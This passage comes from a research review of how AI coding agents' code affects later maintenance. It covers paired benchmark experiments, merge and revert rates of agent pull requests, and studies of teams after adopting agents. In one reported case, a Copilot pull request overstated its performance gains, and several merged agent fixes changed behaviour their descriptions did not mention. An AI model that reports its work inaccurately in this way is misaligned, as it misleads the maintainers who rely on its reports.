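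The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once in a project containing the developers' own versions of the earlier changes (the developer history) and once in a project containing the agent's versions, correct or not (the agent history). It starts each change in a fresh session, so only the code carries over.

Before using a sequence, the researchers replayed the developers' patches in order. After each patch, they ran the tests for that change and all earlier ones. They kept the sequence only if all the tests passed, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails under the agent history, that therefore points to the agent's code rather than a contradiction between the tests.

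One of the sequences comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, which are text files listing the lines that a change adds and removes. The agent was Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first change was to add a helper, `PatchSet.from_string`, that reads a diff from a piece of text. The two versions were:

```
developers:  return cls(StringIO(data))
agent:       return cls(diff.splitlines())
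```

`StringIO` makes a string behave like an open file, so reading `"a\nb\n"` through it line by line gives two lines that keep their line endings. `splitlines` returns the same lines without the endings. The agent's version of the helper failed the hidden tests, which the agent never saw.

The second change was to let the `PatchSet` constructor itself accept text. When the agent started from the developers' code, it converted the text with `StringIO` and passed. When it started from its own code, it reused its earlier `splitlines` logic in the constructor and failed. It also left the broken helper unchanged. Reusing an approach already in the file is normally good practice, but here it spread the mistake to a second function.

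Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs of later changes. The share of new tasks the systems solved was 5.6 percentage points lower on the agent history (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss ranged from 0.5 to 9.5 points across all ten combinations of system and model. It averaged 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third.

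A stricter score also requires the tests for all earlier changes to pass. On that score, the success rate fell from 33.6% on the developer history to 19.6% on the agent history, a drop of 14.0 points (11.9 to 16.1). When an agent succeeded on both histories, it used only about 3% more tokens on the agent history.

These were also single runs, but both histories start from identical code at the first change, so any difference there is noise. The agent-history runs did 1.8 points better at that change (0.0 to 3.7). The difference reached 7 points for individual combinations, so a single system's result is weak evidence. The average losses at later changes are well outside this range.

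### Failing tests that the next agent inherits

Part of the 14-point loss follows from how the stricter score works. An agent that broke something in the first change also fails the stricter score on the second, unless it repairs a fault nobody told it about. Pan and colleagues therefore split the later changes by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved: difference | New task and all earlier tests: developer history | New task and all earlier tests: agent history | Difference |
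|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

In 68% of cases, the agent started from code that already failed earlier tests, and it almost never fixed those failures. The broken code also made the new task harder, and agents solved it 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. Based on the table, these cases account for more than nine-tenths of the total drop in new tasks solved.

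In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task started without the previous feature. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In 26%, a test looked for a name, attribute or parameter that the agent's code didn't have. Some of these last failures may involve working code that used a different name, since 137 of the 300 instructions restate short commit titles and may leave out details that the tests check. But the loss on new tasks was still 4.4 points (1.0 to 7.7) when the researchers counted only wrong results.

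The 68% is also specific to these models. On average, the agents solved only about 43% of the first changes, so more than half of the second changes began with a failing test, regardless of the code's quality. With a stronger agent, or a developer who sent failed work back, fewer second changes would start from broken code.

When the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues also removed 10 cases in which the earlier code had already solved the next task, and 18 that they couldn't check. After that, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code by the stricter score, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The researchers conclude that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point.

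That holds only for the stricter score. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of three points is still possible. Chance alone produced a 1.8-point lead at the first change, so the 2.7 points shouldn't count as evidence that agent code is better.

Code that passes its tests can still cause failures after later changes. The agent had to make parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, work under Python 3. The developers defined replacements for two names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. By the third change, other code in the file relied on the developers' definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because those names didn't exist.

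According to the paper, that other code came from later commits by the project's developers. This is puzzling because the general procedure leaves out commits between the chosen changes. Either way, the example illustrates technical debt well, since the agent's narrow fix was adequate until other code relied on the assumption behind the broader fix. The agents solved 336 tasks when they started from the developers' code, but failed 36 of those when they started from their own working code.

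### Why the two results differ

CodeThread uses only agent code that passed its filter, so the fair comparison is with the SWE-Maintain cases that passed earlier tests. Patel and colleagues found a loss of about 5 points in those cases, while Pan and colleagues found a loss of 1.4 points on CodeThread's new tasks, with an interval from −4.0 to +1.1. These estimates are closer to each other than the papers' conclusions are, but they still suggest different answers to whether agent-written code makes the next change harder.

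The most likely reason is that passing the tests is weaker evidence of working code in CodeThread. The agent's code in SWE-Maintain has passed tests written for the change it made, whereas in CodeThread it has passed the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests, which may not exercise the restored functions, and some tasks have none. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report in a table in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that 97.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have pass-to-pass tests but only 49.1% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro do. For a task without any, CodeThread's filter only requires that the agent's code fail the tests for the next issue, and almost any broken code would do that. Patel and colleagues don't mention excluding such tasks.

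The size of the loss fits this explanation. According to the counts in the CodeThread appendix, the four models together lost about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and about 6 on SWE-bench Pro. But the Pro tasks are also longer and touch more files, which could make the starting code matter more. GPT-5 also lost nothing on the Pro tasks.

Other differences would also push the results apart:

- Pan and colleagues' passing group consists of easier work. Agents met the stricter score on 54.3% of it from the developers' code, against 23.7% for the failing group. Comparing the same tasks on both histories is fair, but the result describes changes that agents can get right. It says little about whether their code would be a good base after a difficult change, because they rarely completed one.
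- The median SWE-Maintain project has 1,744 lines of Python, while the average codebase in the original SWE-bench has 438,000. In a small program, an agent can read every file, so a duplicated or badly placed function is less likely to mislead it.
- The models are from different generations. CodeThread used models from 2025 and early 2026, and SWE-Maintain used two from mid-2026, neither of them the top model in its family.
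- Models may remember the public solutions to old benchmark tasks, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. A remembered patch fits the human code line by line but may not fit an agent's version. That would lower the agent-then-agent score for a reason that has nothing to do with maintainability.

Both experiments are also short. CodeThread has one inherited change and SWE-Maintain at most two, but most of the problems developers associate with technical debt build up over many changes.

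### A later comparison with stronger models

Cuadron and Gupta at Amazon ran a similar comparison in late 2026 that fixes some of these weaknesses. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from 140 Python projects. To isolate the effect of authorship, they had an agent retry each request until its code passed the hidden tests, then gave it the next request both on top of that code and on top of the developers' code. They ran each version eight times to reduce noise.

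Across eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, success rates averaged about one point lower on the agent's code than on the developers' code. The difference ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. For three models, the loss was statistically distinguishable from zero, at 3 to 4 points. The gap didn't widen steadily when measured after 4, 9 and 14 inherited requests, although the estimates after 14 are imprecise.

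This is closer to SWE-Maintain's result than to CodeThread's, and it covers longer chains. But the conditions favoured a small gap. Success on the developers' code was 92 to 97%, so there wasn't much room to see a difference. Because of the retries, the inherited code was the best of several attempts. For each model, the researchers also dropped 40 to 64 of the 140 projects because the model never built a fully verified base. Most of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain.

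Uncaught mistakes did much more harm. When an agent built on one, it failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when it built on the developers' code at the same stage. If the agent learned that the check had failed and repaired the mistake, it was no more likely to fail the next request than if the code had been right all along, though the mistakes that agents managed to repair may have been the simpler ones. Pan and colleagues had found the same pattern with weaker models, so there is fairly strong evidence that unnoticed errors are the main problem for the next agent, at least in small Python projects.

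### When the next maintainer is a person

All three comparisons use an agent to make the next change. An agent can read a long, repetitive file in seconds, while a person might need an afternoon. METR's maintainers rejected a lot of working code for its style and verbosity, and none of these experiments could detect the burden on human readers that concerned them. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on the agent code but decided against it because they would have needed to recruit many developers.

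The closest experiment with people predates autonomous agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned each new participant one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. Whether the first developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second group took or to the quality of its code, and the analysis suggested that any benefit from the earlier AI use was small at most.

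This is mildly reassuring, but the study took place in late 2024 and tested only one later change to one application. The developers in the first group also decided what to keep from the assistant's suggestions, so they could have removed the clumsy code that an unsupervised agent leaves behind.

### What static metrics predict

The two paired experiments give little evidence that static metrics, which score code without running it, predict trouble with the next change. If they did, they could be added to the episode-end reward, because they are available as early as test results. CodeThread's four measures of the inherited code didn't predict which version would lead to failure. Pan and colleagues compared six properties of the agent's earlier change with the developers' version, including size, complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None predicted the cases in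 which the agent failed on its own working code but succeeded on the developers'.

Two properties were associated with success. Agents were more likely to solve a task starting from their own code but not from the developers' when the earlier change had touched functions that the next task also needed to modify. Nobody can use this in advance, because it requires knowing the next task. Simpler code was also associated with success, as advocates of complexity metrics would expect. But the researchers estimated 24 such relationships, and we would expect one or two to look significant by chance.

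These null results are weak evidence that structure doesn't matter. Pan and colleagues had only 36 failures of the relevant kind, and their interval for a typical increase in complexity runs from a tenth of the odds of failure to five times the odds. Both experiments also compare two versions of a small change, so the whole program's complexity barely differs between versions. SlopCodeBench's erosion and verbosity scores describe much larger differences, but nobody has tested the effect of such differences by giving agents the same task on clean and eroded versions of a large program.

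*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) did include large differences in quality, and it found an effect. The researchers took 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, half with healthy scores and half with unhealthy scores on CodeHealth, a metric from 1 to 10 based on patterns such as deep nesting. They asked language models to tidy each program without changing its behaviour, then ran its tests. The models were 15 to 30% less likely to break the healthy programs. CodeHealth also predicted breakage better than program length did. But the programs had only 60 to 120 lines, and two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for CodeScene, the company that sells the metric.

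Static scores may predict how many tokens agents use better than they predict failure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a preregistered study of 465 pull requests written by agents, found that the CodeHealth score predicted how many tokens agents used for review. The main analysis adjusted for the number of changed lines but not for the size of the files the agents had to read, so part of the effect may be that files with worse scores are longer.

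Pan and colleagues advise practitioners to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agent code for style or structural drift. Keeping tests passing is well supported, since failing tests were the clearest predictor of trouble in both their data and Cuadron and Gupta's. The advice against relying on review goes further than the evidence, which comes from agents making a few small changes to small programs. In the parse_crontab case, a structural shortcut passed two rounds of tests before it broke a later change, and a reviewer might have caught it by asking why the fix covered only some of the lines that used the old names.

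## Agent pull requests in public repositories

The experiments described so far gave agents old or invented tasks and measured the results under controlled conditions. Agents also send pull requests to real projects on GitHub, where maintainers decide whether to merge the work and are then responsible for the code they accept. Nobody assigns these tasks at random, so it is harder to tell why one group does better than another.

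### Finding the agents' work

Most studies of these pull requests start from AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) with 456,000 agent PRs. *AIDev* (2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 PRs from 116,211 repositories, that ends on 1 August 2025. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex wrote 87% of the PRs, so any average over all of them mostly reflects Codex.

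The dataset identifies agents by the traces they leave, and *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists the main ones. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches whose names start with the agent's name, Devin and Copilot open PRs from bot accounts, and Claude Code adds a line naming itself as co-author. These traces don't prove that the agent wrote the code, so the researchers checked 325 merged PRs by hand. An agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them and a person in 6%, and the two had shared the work in 22%. The researchers couldn't classify the rest.

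The opposite error, counting an agent's work as human, is harder to catch. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that this happens when contributors keep using an agent but stop it from signing its commits.

### Who gets merged

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) calculates merge rates for AIDev projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), excluding pull requests that were still open. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) does the same for fixes meant to make a program run faster or use fewer resources.

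| Author | All closed PRs: share merged | Closed performance fixes: share merged | Account that opens the PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 73% | the developer's own |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 42% | the developer's own |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 73% | the developer's own |
| Devin | 55.5% | 30% | a bot's |
| Copilot | 55.0% | 50% | a bot's |
| Human | 82.6% | not given | the developer's own |

Taken together, the agents' rate in the first column is about 77%, not far below the human rate. Without Codex it is 58%.

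Codex's high merge rate doesn't necessarily mean better code. A developer who uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually opens the PR themselves and often has the authority to merge it. In the performance study, developers merged their own agent's work in 81% of merged fixes for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. They merged 209 of these 306 fixes within an hour, nearly all without comments. Someone else merged every Copilot and Devin fix for which GitHub recorded who merged it. PRs that developers open themselves aren't always merged, since Cursor's rate is 42%, but a Codex merge often means only that the person who requested the work accepted it.

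Results also vary with the type of task and project. Four of the five agents did worse on performance fixes than on PRs in general. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo et al., 2026) compared 1,130 agent and 1,130 human performance PRs up to June 2026, and found that projects had merged 54.4% of the agents' and 73.3% of the humans'. In Qi and colleagues' sample, software libraries merged 68% of agents' fixes and build tools merged 40%.

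To compare agents and humans under the same maintainers, Qi and colleagues collected every pull request (PR) from the first half of 2025 in the five projects with the most PRs from both groups. After they removed bot and AI-written PRs from the human group, 1,059 agent PRs (nearly all by Devin) and 953 human PRs remained. The projects merged 41% of the agent PRs and 80% of the human PRs.

Agent PRs are merged less often than human ones because fewer of them are approved and because human authors can often merge their own. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent PRs and 53% of the human ones, and projects merged about 95% of the approved PRs in each group. Among the PRs that nobody else had approved, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans', and most of those human PRs were merged by their own authors. If you count only merges by someone other than the author,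 the rates are similar, at 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

One case comes close to a controlled comparison. In crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results in the text sent to a language model. An automated review appeared two minutes later, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it after fourteen.

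### Quick decisions, few reasons

Performance fixes took a median of 1.2 hours to merge and about a day to reject. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that, across all types of PR, the median wait for a first human review was between one and four hours for four of the agents and 12.6 hours for Claude Code, whose PRs were about eight times as large. The review records cover only agent PRs, so they can't show whether PRs written by people are reviewed sooner. They also cover only 5% of Codex's PRs, compared with 51% of Copilot's.

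Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected PRs, 109 from each agent and 109 from people, to find the main reason for each rejection. They found no explanation for 69% of the agents' PRs and 62% of the humans'. The most common reason they did find was that the project had chosen another solution (9% for agents, 16% for humans). Inactivity came next for agents, mostly because Devin closes its own PRs when nobody responds for a week. Reviewers blamed a bug or a broken interface in about 1% of cases in either group.

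The researchers stress that seven rejection reasons appeared only for agent PRs, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the sample had five times as many agent PRs as human ones. Eight agent PRs (1.5%) were rejected as too large. At the same rate, a sample of 109 human PRs would include no such rejections about one time in five. Only one PR was rejected for distrust of AI code, and another of the seven reasons is "not sure".

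These silent rejections would make a poor training signal, because maintainers who close a PR without comment may have found a bug, lost interest, or never looked at it.

### Testing the claims of performance fixes

Performance fixes are a good way to check whether merged pull requests do what they claim, because their claims are measurable. If a pull request claims to make a function twice as fast, anyone can time the old and new versions. Ordinary tests can't check the speedup, since slow and fast code return the same answers.

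Qi and colleagues began with 71,677 agent PRs from a later version of AIDev, which runs to October 2025. They used a text filter and two language models to find 1,613 likely performance fixes, then read these and confirmed 1,262. Projects had closed 1,105 of the confirmed fixes, merging 625 and rejecting 480. The projects gave no reason for 61% of the rejections, close to Nakashima and colleagues' figure for all task types.

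Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections, but the request could settle the matter quickly. In one PR, Copilot changed ten files of a graphics mod for the game Skyrim to store values that the program kept looking up. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot answered that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the PR closed four hours after it opened.

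The researchers then sampled 30 of the rejected fixes that reported a measurement and managed to run 23 of them. They counted a claim as reproduced if the fix achieved at least half the promised improvement, so a fix that claimed to triple the speed had to at least double it. Six claims were reproduced, four fixes were faster but fell short of the threshold, and 13 showed no improvement or made things worse. This was a pilot, since an AI agent made up the test workload for 16 of the 23 fixes and each version ran only three times.

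Some of the rejected work was therefore useful. One fix cut memory allocations per operation from 218 to 27. But of the ten fixes that made the code at least somewhat faster, two broke something else.

The researchers tested 30 merged fixes with a stricter procedure, running the old and new code twelve times each on three sizes of input and judging the result at the largest size. A fix passed if it was reliably at least 5% faster and the measurement was consistent with any number given in its description. Eighteen of the 30 passed, three were faster but missed the number in their descriptions, six showed no real gain, and three were slower.

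The tests that came with these fixes mostly did not show whether the fixes worked either. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed on it. That is normal for pass-to-pass tests, but a fail-to-pass test is also needed to show that a fix had an effect. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because it was slow. Even a speed test can be too lenient to be useful. Copilot wrote one for the build tool rsbuild that allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in 0.04 milliseconds.

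The researchers generated extra tests for the changed lines and found that 14 of the 30 merged fixes altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to the Java library java-util replaced a search through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list and needs it to be sorted. The new search was 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys but 9% slower with the four keys in the PR's own test. It also missed a key if the keys were added in descending order. The PR's own tests failed on the merged code, and the project later fixed the bug.

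These numbers are rough. Even in a random sample, 18 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 42 to 75%, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers picked fixes that were easy to build and run, which favours small changes with small gains. They didn't test human-written fixes the same way, and people may do no better. In Peng and colleagues' sample, only about half of the PRs that offered any evidence of a speed-up included a performance figure, and this held for both agent and human PRs.

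### A merge is early feedback too

Unlike a test result, a merge reflects a person's judgment, but the median decision to merge took 1.2 hours, before anyone had used the change for long. The owner of an audio library merged one Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to save a spectrogram's data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it, but the code never stored the data, so each redraw from the decoded audio still recomputed it. METR's maintainers, who were paid to review every patch, probably set a higher bar.

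Whether a PR is merged also depends heavily on the project. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent PRs accepted 33% of new performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Fixes that changed a test were accepted no more often (55%) than fixes that didn't (58%). Training an agent on merges would partly reward it for submitting to projects that readily accept agent PRs.

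Maintainers do respond to the code, though. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in unmerged ones, which suggests that merged fixes more often replaced code instead of only adding to it. The researchers also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and it picked the merged one 33 times. Its reasons were mostly readability and unnecessary machinery, as with METR's maintainers. The model may have seen the outcomes in training, and some merged fixes had already been improved during review, so its score is probably inflated.

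### What happens after the merge

Several studies from 2026 follow merged code to see whether people later change, repair or remove it. Rahman and colleagues tracked individual lines. If a PR adds 100 lines and someone edits 20 of them two months later, those 20 count as surviving for two months and the other 80 as surviving until the study ends. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines over a longer period and also sorted the later changes by purpose. Kraishan and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) each counted reverts, which undo an earlier change.

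| Study | Merged code followed | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 2,794 PRs (648,959 lines) in 215 projects, for at least five months | Human PRs in the same projects | Agent lines changed at 0.83 times the human rate |
| Xia and Miller | Lines added in 182 projects, May 2025 to May 2026 | Human lines in the same projects | Similar rate of change overall, but 46% more corrective changes to agent code |
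| Kraishan | 26,283 PRs, for 90 days | Human PRs from projects that also had agent PRs | Reverts: Codex 6.1%, Devin 14.5%, humans 11.5% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits from a census of 180 million repositories | Human commits | Claude Code's commits reverted 32% less often |

None of these results suggests that people quickly discard agents' code. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people changed agent and human lines at the same rate for the first two weeks, and later changed agent lines less often. The difference came from Copilot and Codex, while people changed Devin's code about as often as human code.

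The size of that advantage depends on whether you count by PR or by line. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 PRs, where one adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. People then changed 91% of the lines but 1% of the PRs. The figure of 0.83 gives every PR equal weight. Giving every line equal weight raises it to 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so there may be no difference.

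*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) later ran the analysis in 88 ways. The results for Copilot and the other agents that developers supervise were almost always in the same direction. Devin's code seemed to need changing sooner in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. But one commit often edits hundreds of lines, so the researchers also grouped lines by project. Only three of the 22 analyses then still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

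A line of code may survive only because nobody uses it, and people also change good code to add features, so survival isn't the same as quality. Corrective changes are a closer measure. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues that gives some support to Xia and Miller's 46%. It found that 3.68% of agent PRs were followed by a fix within 30 days, against 2.34% of human PRs.

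Researchers usually infer the purpose of a change from its commit message, and when Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the messages. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with them about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model, and one of them checked 100 commits by hand and found close agreement. Xia and Miller's data also run ten months past the end of AIDev's 2025 collection, so agents or their users may have changed. Agents' code plausibly needs somewhat more repair, but the evidence isn't strong.

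Reverts are a cruder measure. Kraishan's human revert rate of 11.5% is about seven times the rate implied by the census, probably in part because he counted any revert that touched a PR's most-changed file, including reverts of other people's work. The census also checked who had last edited a file before a bug fix, and it was an agent less often than chance would predict. But the last editor may not have caused the bug. If a developer introduces a bug and an agent then corrects a comment in the same file before the bug is fixed, this method attributes the bug to the agent.

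Security results conflict as well. Xia and Miller found that agents introduced more weaknesses than people did. Kraishan found suspicious patterns in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human ones, though Claude Code's rate was 9.5%. Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns, while Xia and Miller ran security scanners on the files before and after each change.

Xia and Miller found that for every additional 10 percentage points of its changes that a project merged without review, its extra burden of correcting agent code, relative to human code, was about 6% higher. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, such as having weaker tests, so this doesn't prove that review prevents corrections. Rahman and colleagues found that humans make most of the later changes to agents' code, by every measure they used.

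### Why the comparisons stay uncertain

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may pick small, well-specified ones where the code would last longer whoever wrote it. When Rahman and colleagues compared PRs of the same type in the same project, the advantage of Copilot and Codex hardly changed. But PRs of the same type can still differ in difficulty, since a "bug fix" can be a typo correction or the result of a week of debugging.

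Undisclosed AI use makes agents and people look more alike than they are. Suppose 12% of agents' changes and 9% of people's changes need a later fix. If agents wrote a third of the changes labelled human, the human rate would appear to be 10%, and the measured gap would be two percentage points instead of three.

Xia and Miller also found that the burden of maintaining agents' code varied widely between projects, so an average describes few of them well. Comparing code within the same project helps, but even there, agent and human code are screened differently before merging. In Qi and colleagues' five projects, someone other than the author had approved about four-fifths of the merged agent PRs and under two-thirds of the merged human ones, so Devin's merged code had been screened more than the human code. Codex's merged code could have had less screening than human code, because so many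 developers merge its work themselves.

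## Quality and output after teams adopt coding agents

To study individual pull requests, researchers need to know which code an agent wrote. Others avoid that problem by measuring whole projects, companies or developers before and after they start using the tools, but adoption changes several things at once. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and 5 need repair. After adopting agents, it merges 200 a month and 14 need repair. At the old defect rate, 10 would have needed repair. The other four might come from worse code, from reviewers having less time for each change, or from harder work that the team wouldn't have attempted before.

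### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor code editor between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption from the first commit that touched a file or folder of instructions for Cursor, which they could recognise by name. Most of the projects were small, with a median of 51 stars and three contributors.

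The researchers then matched each adopter with three similar projects that never adopted Cursor. Each match had the same main programming language and a similar estimated chance of adopting, based on the previous six months of activity. Some adopters shared a match, so there were 1,380 comparison projects.

The study used the comparison projects and the adopters' own earlier months to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without Cursor. In an invented example, a project has 100 warnings before adoption, and warnings in projects without Cursor then rise by 10%, so the prediction is 110. If the project actually has 143, the estimated effect is 143 / 110, or 30% more. This difference-in-differences design assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other projects. The two groups did move in parallel before adoption.

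| Measure, per project and month | Average change after adoption | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

(The intervals follow from the published standard errors. The warnings come from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely bugs, security weaknesses and maintenance problems.)

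The gain in speed was brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month. After two months, neither commits nor lines added were reliably above the predicted level. Warnings and complexity stayed high for all six months plotted.

Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as it grows. A second analysis therefore compared projects of similar size and growth rate. In that comparison, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but was still associated with 9% more complexity. This suggests that the extra warnings came mostly from there being more code, while some of the extra complexity came from how the code was written. No other study in this group tries to separate worse code from more code. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the second analysis also controls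 for the previous month's complexity, so its estimate is closer to an immediate effect than a total one.

The second analysis also estimated that a project whose complexity doubles adds about 39% fewer lines the next month, going by the coefficient in the results table. The paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't follow from that coefficient. Complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's boost, but it rose by 42%, so technical debt can't be the main reason the gain disappeared. He, Miller and colleagues suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Consistent with this, output was still higher in the months when somebody edited a project's Cursor settings.

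The study can't isolate the effect of review because its data don't record how carefully anyone read the new code. It also can't show who used Cursor or for what, and 382 of the adopting projects may have used other AI tools. The effects were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, which is what you'd expect if Cursor caused the effects.

### A company that set out to double its output

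Hao He also led a later study in a very different setting, a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged PRs per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. No employee of the company is an author.

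Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that rise may have happened without AI, so the researchers also compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, which combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a larger gain that builds up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

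The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The quality measures changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of PRs that were reverts fell slightly. This is the best evidence against a sudden fall in quality after adoption, because it covers a whole company for more than two years and includes the use of Claude Code during the period when Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out.

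The share of PRs that are reverts is still fairly weak evidence about the code itself, because it doesn't show which change each revert undid and can fall even when the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of use, each developer opened an estimated 1.8 times as many PRs and 1.4 times as many reverts. If 3 of every 100 PRs had been reverts before, there would now be 4.2 in 180, or 2.3%. Bug-fix PRs also grew faster than feature PRs, at 2.6 times against 2.1, but without the company's bug tracker, nobody can tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The researchers checked whether developers opened more bug fixes than features in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored PR and found no difference, but that check misses any repair by a colleague.

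The number of PRs tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of PRs reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI bots rose from 19% to 84%. If the 89% applied in early 2025, 11 of every 100 PRs at that time had no human reviewer. By April 2026, there were 310 PRs for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer.

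Human review weakened while agent quality and automated review also changed, and their effects can't be separated using one company's records. Steady revert rates might mean that agents' code was as good as people's, that review bots caught what people used to catch, or that nobody had noticed the problems yet. He, Agarwal and colleagues say their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability, and they claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

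Human-written code may also be getting less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for every type of PR, and the rate for PRs with no sign of AI use fell to that of PRs with AI traces. PRs with AI traces were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. If reviewers have less time for everything, a before-and-after comparison of a whole project will include the resulting mistakes in human code in the measured effect of adopting agents.

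### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 to see how much of the extra code goes beyond a merged PR and becomes software that people use. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells GitHub Copilot, but the three economists work at MIT and Wharton. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who now look like non-users are using AI privately.

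Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, by 140% after adding agents that work alongside the developer, and by 180% after adding agents that work on their own. The effect of all three together shrinks at each step towards a finished product:

| What the developer produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
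| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

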